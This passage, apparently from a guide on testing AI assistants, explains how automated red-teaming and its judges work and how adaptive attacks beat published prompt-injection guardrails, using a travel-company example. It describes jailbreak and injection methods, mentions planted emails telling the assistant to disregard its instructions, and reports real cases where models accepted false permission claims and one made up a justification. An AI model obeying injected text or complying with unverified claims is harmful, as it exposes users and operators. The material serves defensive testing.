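Crescendo, which escalates a conversation gradually, rose from last place to second, while Foot-in-the-Door fell from second place to last. The smaller budget hardly affected Crescendo, so its success doesn't depend on a long search. Foot-in-the-Door also did well with the smaller budget, but most of its successes no longer counted when the other judges had to agree.

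Using the same judge for every system doesn't fully solve this problem. Write α for the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the rate a judge reports is, on average:

reported rate = recall × α + false positive rate × (1 − α)

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still report different attack success rates for them. In the researchers' example, half of the attacks on each system succeed, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge detected 76% of the successful attacks on the first system (its recall) and wrongly counted 16% of the failed ones as successful (its false positive rate), it would report a success rate of 46%. If those figures were 90% and 30% on the second system, it would report 60%. The second system would look less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

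Repeated tries make false positives worse. Suppose no attack ever works, but the judge wrongly counts 1% of replies as successes. After 50 tries per goal, it would report that attackers had reached about 40% of the goals, if its mistakes were independent. A person therefore needs to read the reported successes, especially when a goal has only one.

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define success precisely, check that the goals are harmful, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method. The travel company should also fix the number of conversations per goal and turns per conversation before it compares two products. It doesn't need a judge for refunds, because the payment records show whether an attack worked.

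## How does automated red-teaming work?

Trying every goal in several long conversations takes people a lot of time, and the travel company would have to repeat the work after each update. Automated red-teaming uses software to do most of this work. An *attacker model* writes test messages, the *target* (the system under test) replies, and a *judge* grades each reply. The grades then guide the next round of messages.

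### The loop

Most methods are variations on this outline:

```
best = a plain request for the goal
repeat until the budget runs out:
    attempts = attacker rewrites best, using past replies and scores
    for each attempt:
        reply = target answers the attempt
        score = judge grades the reply against the goal
        if score counts as a success: save the attempt and stop
    best = the attempts with the highest scores
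```

Suppose the travel company's testers create two dummy customers and give the second one a booking with an invented code. The attacker model chats as the first customer and tries to get the second customer's code.

In the first round, it simply asks for the code. The assistant refuses and explains that it can discuss only the customer's own bookings. The judge gives this reply 1 out of 10.

In the second round, the attacker model writes two new versions. One adds a made-up reason for needing the code. The assistant refuses again, but its refusal mentions that the other customer has a booking, so the judge gives this version a 4. The second version asks how booking codes work in general. The assistant replies with a passage from the help pages, and the judge gives this version a 2.

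The software keeps the version that scored 4. In the third round, the attacker model generates a question about the trip instead of a request for the code. The assistant's summary of the trip includes the code, and the run ends after four attempts. The underlying fault is in the booking tool, which returned a stranger's record, so the company should fix the tool instead of blocking one way of asking.

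An ordinary script can confirm this success by looking for the invented code in the reply. But a yes-or-no check would have marked both attempts in the second round as failures, leaving the software no basis for choosing which one to develop. A model can therefore give partial scores during the search, while the script decides whether an attack has succeeded.

### What each method searches

Researchers had worked out the main versions of the loop by the end of 2024. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one model to write test questions in bulk, put the questions to a chatbot, and used a classifier to pick out offensive replies. The simplest form of this method has no loop, because earlier replies don't affect later questions.

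PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) added a feedback loop. Its attacker model revises a single prompt based on the target's last reply, and often finds a jailbreak in fewer than twenty attempts. But if the first idea is bad, PAIR can use all its attempts refining it.

TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) develops several prompts at once and drops the weak ones. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran it from three starting prompts. At each of five levels, the attacker model wrote three versions of every surviving prompt, and the software kept at most eight. These settings allow about 250 attempts per goal.

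Rainbow Teaming searches for a varied set of attacks rather than a single best one. It keeps a grid with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and each cell holds the best attack so far for that combination. The attacker model rewrites an attack from one cell to suit another, and the new version replaces the attack already in that second cell if it works better.

Reinforcement learning changes the attacker model itself. For each goal, the attacker writes a group of attacks, and each attack earns a reward r of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. Two recent attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, then compare each attack with the rest of its group:

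A = (r − μ) / σ

Here μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. If two attacks out of eight work, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each working attack gets a value of +1.73 and each failed one gets −0.58. Training makes attacks with positive values more likely and the others less likely. If all eight fail, their rewards all equal the average and the attacker learns nothing from them, so training can be hard to get started against a strong target.

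Once trained, such an attacker can produce thousands of attacks with little compute, while TAP must start a new search for each one. *PISmith* (2026) also reports that its attacker usually succeeded against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model against which every fixed attack in the comparison failed.

Multi-turn attackers search for the next message in a conversation. Crescendo starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. GOAT, from Meta, has the attacker model reason about the latest reply before it chooses how to continue.

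| Family | Early example | What it searches | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation and filtering | Perez and colleagues | Many separate prompts | None while writing, then a classifier to sort the replies |
| Iterative refinement | PAIR | Drafts of one prompt | The last reply and its score |
| Tree search | TAP | Several branching drafts | Scores fine enough to rank them |
| Search for variety | Rainbow Teaming | A grid of harms and styles | A comparison with each cell's current best |
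| Reinforcement learning | RL-Hammer and PISmith, both recent | The attacker model's weights | A reward for each of thousands of attempts |
| Multi-turn attack | Crescendo, GOAT | The next message | The conversation so far |

He et al. compared TAP with a genetic search that keeps a grid, much as Rainbow Teaming does. Both methods used the same attacker model, the same judge and about 250 attempts on each of 40 tasks. Against OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, TAP hijacked the agent on 50% of tasks and the genetic search on 92.5%. TAP also trailed the genetic search on two other models, by 40% to 70% on one and 7.5% to 17.5% on the other. TAP may have done worse because it discards weak-looking attempts early, including some that might have led to successful attacks.

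### What newer attackers remember

PAIR and TAP start from scratch for every goal. *TRAP* (Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) arranges 164 known attack strategies in a tree with 11 main branches. It learns which branches work against a particular target and uses that knowledge for later goals. It also stores successful attacks to build on.

TRAP made at most ten attempts at each of 520 harmful requests and succeeded on between 45.6% and 97.9% of them on six of seven models. No method succeeded on the seventh, GPT-OSS-120B. TAP's best result was 31.9% and PAIR's was 8.7%. These comparisons favour TRAP, because the methods had different budgets and TRAP's memory began with successful attacks from other methods and from people. In a smaller test on GPT-4o mini, a version of TRAP with a fixed memory succeeded on 61.5% of the requests, and a version without memory succeeded on 23.1%.

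TRAP's ranking of strategies is more useful to a tester than its overall score. Attacks that hide or obscure text ranked first of eight groups on DeepSeek-V3.2 and last on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is another reason not to rely on attacks collected on a different model.

### Searching over tool calls

An agent can agree to a harmful request and then fail to carry it out because it calls the wrong tool or lacks a permission. *T-MAP* (2026) therefore judges an attack by the actions the agent completes.

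Like Rainbow Teaming, T-MAP keeps a grid of eight types of harm by eight styles of attack. In each round, one model analyzes why an attack in one cell succeeded and why the attack in another cell failed. A second model uses this analysis to write a new attack for the second cell. The agent runs it in a sandbox, and a judge grades the result as a refusal, a tool error, a partial success or a complete success.

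T-MAP also builds a map of tool calls. For each pair of consecutive calls, the map records how often that step worked or failed, and the reasons. In a test of the travel assistant, it might show that a booking lookup followed by a refund usually works, but that a refund on another person's booking fails because the server checks the login. The attacker model can then search for sequences without the steps that tend to fail.

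The researchers tested T-MAP on GPT-5-mini in five environments: Gmail, Slack, a web browser, a file system and a tool that runs code. Each method had 300 attempts per environment. T-MAP ended with a fully successful attack in 57.8% of the grid's cells. A search that rewrote prompts in the manner of Rainbow Teaming, without studying the tool calls, reached 32.5%, and a single attempt per cell reached 1.9%. T-MAP's relative advantage was largest in the web browser, where it reached 37.5%, compared with 3.1% for the Rainbow-style search.

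When the researchers removed the map, T-MAP's success rate fell from 58.4% to 45.7% in a separate set of runs, and tool errors nearly doubled. So some of the failures in simpler tests probably come from clumsy attacks and are weak evidence that the agent is safe. A company whose test records many tool errors shouldn't count them all as successful defences.

The 57.8% is the share of cells, measured after many attempts, so it doesn't mean that most individual attacks work. The sandboxes also lacked many of the permission checks and confirmation steps that real products put around their tools. With a strict refund tool, T-MAP might find many ways to make the travel assistant request a bad refund but few that get it paid.

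### An example from financial services

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) give a complete example of a multi-turn test in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*. With help from financial experts and a language model, they wrote 989 prompts about misconduct such as insider trading, money laundering and insurance fraud. They first sent each prompt once to nine open-weight models.

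If a model didn't give a harmful answer, an attacker model, DeepSeek-V3.2, continued the conversation. It chose each new question by:

qₜ₊₁ = A(r, Hₜ, φₜ)

A is the attacker model and r is the type of risk under test. Hₜ is the whole conversation up to turn t, including the target's replies, and φₜ is the judges' feedback on the latest reply. The conversation ended at the first harmful answer or after five turns.

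The feedback includes the judges' verdict and their reasons. A bank customer sees only the assistant's replies, so this attacker had more help than most real attackers would.

Three models served as judges: a large gpt-oss-safeguard, a large general-purpose Qwen3 model and a mid-sized model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family. Each judge labelled a reply as a refusal, a safe alternative or a harmful disclosure. A reply counted as harmful if at least two of the three said so. These are the shares of prompts that had produced a harmful disclosure by each turn, for four of the nine models:

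| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | 53.3% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 93.8% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.4% | 65.0% | 72.2% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 98.3% |
| Olmo-3-32B-Think | 91.7% | 95.5% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 98.6% |

Nemotron-3-Nano did best on the first message, but Qwen3-30B-A3B did much better by the fifth turn. Of the prompts that Nemotron-3-Nano resisted at first, 91% eventually got a harmful answer, compared with 51% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

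The absolute rates are probably much higher than a bank would see in its own product. The system prompt told the models to play a former rogue trader who explains financial crime frankly and without moral judgement, which is close to the opposite of what a bank would write. The judges also read the models' intermediate reasoning, which many products hide from users. The researchers didn't test frontier models or any model with more than 72 billion parameters.

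Dimino and colleagues also gave each model a risk score from −0.6 to 0.5, where lower is worse. The score falls when harmful answers are more severe and the judges agree about them, and rises when a model offers safe alternatives. Scores fell as conversations went on, and the researchers conclude that the later disclosures were more severe.

The score doesn't show this, because it also falls when harmful answers merely become more common. Between the first and fifth turns, Nemotron-3-Nano's harmful answers rose by 80%, but its score worsened by only 26%, from −0.211 to −0.266. If anything, this suggests the later disclosures were milder or that the judges agreed less about them.

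### How judges go wrong

The main results of the financial study depend on its three judges, with no comparison to human labels. Requiring two votes out of three removes some random errors, but it doesn't help when judges make the same mistake.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the judgments of four judge models with those of people on more than 6,000 replies from models under attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judge models were right only slightly more often than chance. For some attack goals, they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong.

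Those results make the judges look somewhat worse than a normal test would, because people labelled only replies that another judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. But a test reports flagged replies as successful attacks, so errors among them matter most.

Mirbagheri and Sadeghzadeh gave the same set of replies to nine automated judges and three people. Balanced accuracy in this table is the average of the share of jailbreaks that the judge recognised and the share of other replies that it correctly passed.

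| Judge | Replies it called jailbreaks | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 79.2% | 64% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 73.3% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43.3% | 92% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 41.7% | 92% |
| TRAP's own judge | 32.5% | 74% |
| Judge released with the FlipAttack method | 23.3% | 74% |
| Majority of three people | 45.8% | – |

A company could report an attack success rate of 23% or 79% for the same replies, depending on the judge it used. The list of refusal phrases did worst because it counts any reply without a familiar refusal as a success, even if the reply is useless. A ninth judge, Claude Opus 5, declined to grade part of the set, so its figure isn't comparable.

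HarmBench's classifier was one of the two best judges in this test, but its accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* was as low as 45% on replies from a small Llama model. The two tests used different replies and selected them differently, so a judge's good score on one set of replies is weak evidence that it will work on another.

Newer judges have the same problem. *MultiBreak* graded its attacks with both Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard, and the attack success rates from the two judges differed by about 30% on two of the target models. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) gave several language models a plain instruction to judge the reply, and their F1 scores ranged from 7 to 58 out of 100.

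### When the search exploits the judge

Repeated tries alone increase the number of false positives, which are harmless replies that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. The search loop can add even more because it keeps whatever scores well, including these false positives.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* examined an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and can try it up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack. The researchers then corrected each attack's rate for the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right:

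corrected rate = reported rate × precision

After correction for the judge's false positives, Best-of-N was the weakest attack. If a judge reports a 60% success rate but only half its flags are right, the corrected rate is 30%. This correction doesn't add the successes that the judge missed, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

The researchers also followed several attacks as they progressed. People didn't find the later replies consistently more harmful than the earlier ones, although the attacks were supposed to be improving.

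One remedy is to collect several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If 30% of flags are right and the errors are independent, one flagged reply gives a 30% chance that the attack really worked. With five, the chance that at least one is genuine is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83, or 83%

A judge's errors may not be independent, because it can make the same mistake about five similar replies. A second judge that isn't used in the search also helps, since the attacker hasn't been able to adapt to it.

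### Checking a judge against people

The travel company should choose its judge by testing the candidates on its own assistant's replies. *ATTCK-R* (2026) took this approach before its main experiments. Two PhD students in cybersecurity labelled 279 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. Of the three candidate judges, GPT-OSS-20B had the highest F1 score, 86, so the researchers used it. GPT-4o mini scored 66, and the third candidate scored 62.

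People need to read replies that the judge passed as well as replies that it flagged. Suppose the company's judge flags 100 of 1,000 replies, and people confirm 60 of them. The judge's precision is 60%. They also read 90 of the 900 unflagged replies, chosen at random, and find one success, which suggests about ten in total. The best estimate is then 70 successes instead of 100, and the judge's recall is:

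60 / 70 ≈ 0.86, or 86%

The estimate of ten missed successes is very rough because it depends on a single reply, so the company should read more unflagged replies if misses matter. It should also repeat the check for each target and type of attack. The people checking the replies shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, because it may influence their own.

Human labels aren't perfect either. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two people agreed on only 76% of 288 outputs, while a GPT-5-mini judge agreed with each of them on more than 81%. The disagreement between the two people limits how precisely anyone can measure the judge, though it doesn't prove that the judge was better than they were. The people who checked *RedDarwin* (2026) came much closer to each other, counting 42% and 45% of 100 replies as successes, and the judge counted 47%.

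The difference probably depends on how clearly the researchers defined success. It is easier to agree on whether a reply "reveals the dummy booking code" than on whether it "gives harmful travel advice". For agents, *T-MAP* defined four levels of success, and its judge's grades had a correlation of 0.83 with human grades on 96 attacks. This is good agreement, but the judge could still misgrade individual attacks.

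### Thousands of successes, few weaknesses

Even if every reported success is genuine, the total may be a poor measure of how many weaknesses a system has. In November 2026, Zorz reported in Help Net Security (*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*) that training agents on a larger collection of attacks had left them easier to hijack. The research comes from *PIPETTE*, by He and colleagues.

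Researchers ran two automated attack methods, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small models on 560 practice tasks, then trained each model to resist the attacks that had worked. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith found working attacks for 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks in total, while RL-Hammer found them for 33% of the tasks and produced 4,282. The researchers then tested the retrained models with three attack methods not used in the training and recorded the highest success rate of the three.

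| Model and training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 tasks | 19 of 40 tasks |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, copying correct actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four cases. But two of those differences are only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance, and even the third, 19 against 11, isn't conclusive. The experiment suggests that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but it is weaker evidence that a larger collection makes a defence worse.

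The researchers' explanation is convincing, though. An attacker model that finds a working trick, such as falsely claiming that the user's task is finished, earns the same reward for repeating it on the next task. RL-Hammer can give a bonus for variety, but the bonus is based on differences in wording, so the attacker could earn it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

He and colleagues measured variety by technique instead. A language model described how each successful attack redirected the agent, and software reduced these descriptions to a small set of basic techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that set explained attacks from a separate collection. The score for RL-Hammer's attacks on Qwen3-4B levelled off at around 0.20 early in the run, as later successes mostly repeated earlier techniques and added hardly any new ones.

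Their own attacker earns a bonus for new techniques:

bonus = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. "Explained" is a score from 0 to 1 for how well known techniques account for the attack. A failed attack earns no bonus, however original it is. A working attack earns no bonus if known techniques explain it fully, and a bonus of 0.8 if its "explained" score is 0.2.

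With this bonus, the score on Qwen3-4B reached about 0.60. The attacker also collected 8,299 working attacks, more than either of the other attackers, and training on them gave the lowest hijacking rates in all four cases. So a large collection can be very useful if it is varied. However, the collections also differed in size and in how the researchers sampled them, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

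The travel company can apply the same idea without training a model. If a test produces 500 successful attempts to get a stranger's booking, the company should group them by cause before counting weaknesses. Perhaps 480 succeed because the booking tool accepts a name supplied in the chat without checking it, and 20 because the assistant repeats old notes from its memory. The test has then found two weaknesses, and fixing the first would stop 96% of the successful attempts but leave the second open.

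Testers can also group attacks on an agent by the sequence of tool calls the agent makes. *T-MAP* found an average of 21.8 distinct sequences per environment that led to a complete success, compared with 12.8 for the Rainbow-style search. Different sequences can share a cause, so someone still has to read the attacks to finish grouping them.

### PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo

Companies don't have to build the loop themselves. Three well-known open-source tools provide most of the parts.

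garak works like a scanner. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 *probes*, each of which sends prompts designed to expose one kind of weakness. A matching *detector* checks the replies. Some probes are fixed lists and others adapt to the target, including versions of TAP and GOAT. The scanner can test a bare model or a complete application with its guardrails and tools.

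By default, garak generates five replies to each prompt. That catches some weaknesses a single try would miss, but if a prompt works 2% of the time, five independent tries have only about a 10% chance of exposing the weakness.

Microsoft's *PyRIT* describes a toolkit for assembling attacks. It includes ready-made attacks, such as Crescendo and TAP, and ways to connect them to models, web services and web pages. Testers combine an attack with *converters*, which change the form of a prompt, and *scorers*, which grade the replies. A scorer can be a language model or custom code, so the travel company could write one that looks for the dummy booking code. PyRIT also has a graphical interface for attacking a system by hand, and it stores every conversation and score for later review.

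In Promptfoo, a *plugin* determines what a test tries to elicit, such as personal data, and a *strategy* determines how the test tries to elicit it. Promptfoo's *Red Team Strategies* distinguishes static strategies, which apply a fixed change to a prompt, from dynamic ones, which use an attacker model and succeed more often but cost more. Companies can write tests for their own policies, and the tool can label results by frameworks such as OWASP's list and the EU's AI Act.

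| | garak | PyRIT | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the tests | More than 190 ready-made probes | Datasets and attacks that the tester combines | Plugins that generate tests, plus the company's own policies |
| Multi-turn attackers | GOAT and others | Crescendo and others | GOAT and several of its own |
| Main way to use it | Command line | Python code or a graphical interface | Configuration file, including in automated software builds |
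| Probably most useful for | A broad first scan | Custom attacks and work by experts | Repeated tests of a product's own rules |

The last row is a judgement based on the documentation, which lists features but doesn't measure which tool finds more weaknesses. A company can also use more than one tool.

Promptfoo's *Multi-turn Jailbreaks Strategy* shows limits of five or ten turns, depending on the strategy, and by default a conversation stops at the first success. This saves money, but it leaves only one flagged reply per conversation, and the judge may have flagged it wrongly. The company can let conversations continue after a success, or run more conversations for the goals that matter most.

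Some of Promptfoo's multi-turn strategies also resend the whole conversation with each message by default, which suits a model that doesn't store earlier messages. The travel assistant keeps its own history, so the company should change this setting. Otherwise, the assistant will receive every earlier message again with each new one.

Developers can easily overrate a clean result from any of these tools. The documentation for another tool, Strands Agents' *Red teaming*, warns that a pass is "evidence, not a guarantee", because a language model graded a limited number of cases and the target's replies vary. It also advises developers to save successful attacks and rerun them after changes. The travel company would save the conversation that revealed the dummy booking code and replay it whenever someone updates the booking tool.

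## Do guardrails hold against attackers who adapt to them?

Many guardrails do very well on a *static test set*, which is a fixed list of attacks collected in advance, but badly against an *adaptive attacker*, who changes method in response to the defence and its replies. Replaying a saved attack shows whether a fix still works, but the person who wrote the attack will probably move on to another one.

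In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. They got the rate above 90% for most of the 12. The paper appeared in 2026 at USENIX Security, a leading security conference.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

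Three of the defences change the text that the model reads. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording tuned automatically against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Another four are guard models: Meta's Prompt Guard, Google's Model Armor, PIGuard and a detector from Protect AI.

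Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a second model the text under inspection, with instructions to repeat a secret word and ignore the text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs an agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, planted text probably caused the call, since the second run didn't include the user's request.

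| Kind of defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | As low as 1% | 95% or more |
| Training | 2% for MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering with a guard model | 0% to 28% | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | 0% to 23% for MELON, depending on the model | 95% for MELON, and every attempt to redirect Data Sentinel's model |

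These figures come from different tests and models, so they can't rank the defences.

The researchers used four kinds of attack, none of them new, and picked the ones most likely to work against each defence. The first used a model's internals to calculate which tokens to change. It was the least reliable, and they tried it only on RPO. The second trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning. The third was a search loop like those in the previous section, with up to 800 attempts per scenario. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

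Many successful attacks presented the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task, which explains why repeating the user's request didn't help. Keeping the defence's design secret didn't help much either. The search beat MELON in 76% of scenarios on a Llama model without a description of how the defence worked, and in 95% with one.

### Why a fixed list of attacks misleads

In the agent tests, the fixed attack was a single template that the researchers filled in with different goals. It never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so a guardrail that did nothing would have had a perfect score on this test. The adaptive search succeeded against the same unprotected model in 75% of scenarios.

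The 1% in the table has a similar explanation. It comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the markers had hardly any effect.

Developers also tend to build defences with the same public attacks that they later use for testing. Suppose the travel company collects 500 planted emails that all order the assistant to disregard its instructions, and trains a guard model on half of them. The guard model may catch the whole other half because it has learned what such orders look like. But that training would not help it flag an email that describes the same bad refund as a routine accounting step.

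A high score on a varied list of attacks isn't enough either, because an attacker needs only one that the guardrail misses, and can search for it. PIGuard caught most of the injections in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, but Nasr and colleagues searched for attacks that would beat it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their successful searches typically took 46 attempts.

Static test sets can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models were bound to do worse than the new one. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If OpenAI built that set the same way, some of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. Half of OpenAI's fixed prompts do come from an attacker model that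 it didn't use in training, which is a useful precaution.

### People against automated search

The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. In each scenario, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

This comparison favours the human attackers, because up to several hundred of them worked on each scenario, while the search had only one run. Results varied a lot between runs, so Nasr and colleagues expect the search would do considerably better with several fresh starts.

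Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. So the search was roughly as good as a strong individual, and the crowd was better than either. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked, which an outsider who emails the travel company can't do.

A company that can't afford a competition can still use both methods. It can run the search several times from different starting points and have a few people spend a day or two on the goals that matter most. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling the human testers exactly which defences are in place. They also suggest that developers, who often know best where the weaknesses are, try to break their own defences by hand.

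### Why no test can prove a guardrail secure

One working attack shows that a guardrail can be beaten, but many failed attacks don't show that it is secure. If 1,000 attempts all fail, the 3/n rule of thumb puts the success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks of the same kind. That limit may not hold for a real attacker, who doesn't pick attacks at random from the tester's list.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". That result is still informative if the testers tried hard, but it means little if they spent an afternoon with an old list of attacks. The travel company should therefore ask how long the testers spent, how many attempts they made and whether they knew how the guardrail worked.

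Stronger assurance has to come from the system's design. The researchers didn't test CaMeL and similar systems because most of the researchers' attacks couldn't have worked on an agent that plans its actions before reading outside data. A refund tool with no field for another bank account gives the same kind of assurance.

The study tested only whether an attacker with ample resources could break each defence, not how hard that would be for an ordinary attacker. The search received each guard model's verdict and confidence score, which a customer in a chat window wouldn't see. The reinforcement-learning attacker got the description of the defence from its developers' paper. These assumptions are more realistic if the guard model is public, because an attacker can practise on a copy.

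The researchers also tested most defences one at a time, while a real product often has several. They did pair MetaSecAlign with other defences. Adding PIGuard lowered the search's success rate from 96% of scenarios to 64%, which is still far from safe.

The paper is also a little too harsh on prompting defences. It concludes that they add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the search's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. The researchers may be right that a larger budget would overcome GPT-5 Mini with any of the defences, but they didn't test it.

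### Raising the attacker's cost

A guardrail may be worth having even if a determined expert can beat it, because most harmful conversations don't involve experts. A customer who asks how many sleeping tablets to take isn't trying to get past the guardrail, so a guard model's accuracy on ordinary messages is a fair guide to how well it will protect her. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can stop unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

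Against people who do adapt, the case for guardrails is that they raise the cost of an attack. These are the search's results on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the median number of attempts in the scenarios where it succeeded:

| Defence | Scenarios where the attack succeeded | Median attempts needed | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 14 | 75% |
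| Prompt Guard | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard hindered attackers the most, but software can make 46 attempts quickly and cheaply. With PIGuard, the agent also completed only about half as many harmless tasks. Prompt Guard hindered attackers less but hardly affected harmless tasks, so it is probably a better choice for the travel company.

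The same defence can cost a person much more than it costs a program. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 0.4% with it. The average number of submissions per success is:

1 / 0.111 ≈ 9 without MELON

1 / 0.004 = 250 with MELON

These rates are rough because different people attempted each challenge, with different amounts of effort. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded more often with Prompt Guard in front of it (23.8%) than without it (9.3%), probably because of who took part.

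Whether making attacks harder deters attackers depends on what they stand to gain. Few people would make 250 attempts by hand for a €120 refund to their own card, but a file of customers' passport details might be worth weeks of work. Once someone posts a working attack online, others can also reuse it with almost no effort. The company therefore has to notice attacks and fix the weakness quickly, so that the next attacker has to find a new one.

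Another way to measure how well guardrails hold is the time experts need to break them. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that attacks leading companies' models with their cooperation. The team needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. UK AISI reports this as a 40-fold increase. Davies attributes it to targeted investment by the companies, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak. The team had still broken every model it had tested.

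Expert hours are an imprecise measure. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes don't include the time spent inventing the attack. Testers may also have help that criminals lack. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, it could use unreleased prototypes and see the reasoning of the company's safety monitors, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that the team could test others separately. An outsider would probably have needed longer.

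In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that took months of expert work and defeated classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The paper advised providers to monitor patterns across many queries instead of judging each one alone. The travel company could, for example, pause an account after ten blocked messages and have someone read them. That would interrupt most attacks that need dozens of attempts, unless the attacker keeps opening new accounts or practises on a copy of the guard model first.

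### What real attackers did

Attackers in lab studies may work much harder than criminals do. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompts that real attackers had typed into AI coding tools and chatbots. The attackers had accidentally left the logs exposed online.

Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target or were taking part in an authorised security test. Others split the work across several sessions, or saved a claim of permission in the model's memory so that they didn't have to repeat it. Talos found no elaborate encoding or other advanced tricks.

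In one case, a model correctly warned that a bulk email campaign looked deceptive. The operator then claimed that the recipients were former users of his site. The model accepted this without evidence and made up an explanation for records that contradicted the claim.

Refusals sometimes hindered attackers. One man with little programming knowledge was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, apparently from nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions. The model eventually objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tool. Another attacker spent a long time arguing with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards and made quick progress. In other logs, models demanded proof of authorisation or declined to run an exploit against a live website.

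The attackers' skill made a large difference. Novices could produce working malicious programs but struggled to improve or repair them. The operators of one advanced toolkit divided attacks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole plan. Talos found almost no sign that any model had refused.

Talos gives no success rate, and its sample isn't random. People who gave up after the first refusal would have left little to find, so the logs probably understate how often safeguards work. Security work is also an especially hard case for guardrails, because a professional tester and a criminal may ask for the same thing. Even so, the logs undermine the claim that guardrails make misuse difficult, since falsely claiming permission takes almost no effort.

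They also show that attackers can switch to another model. A safeguard that withholds general knowledge or code can make an attacker's task no harder than getting the same help from the easiest alternative model. The travel company is in a better position because anyone who wants its money or its customers' itineraries has to get them from its own systems, even if an uncensored model helps write the attack.

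In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Nick Biasini of Talos tells companies "Don't trust model guardrails" and advises them to build their own. So the travel company should never accept a claim of permission as proof, like the customer's statement that she books travel for her office.

### How hard current models are to break

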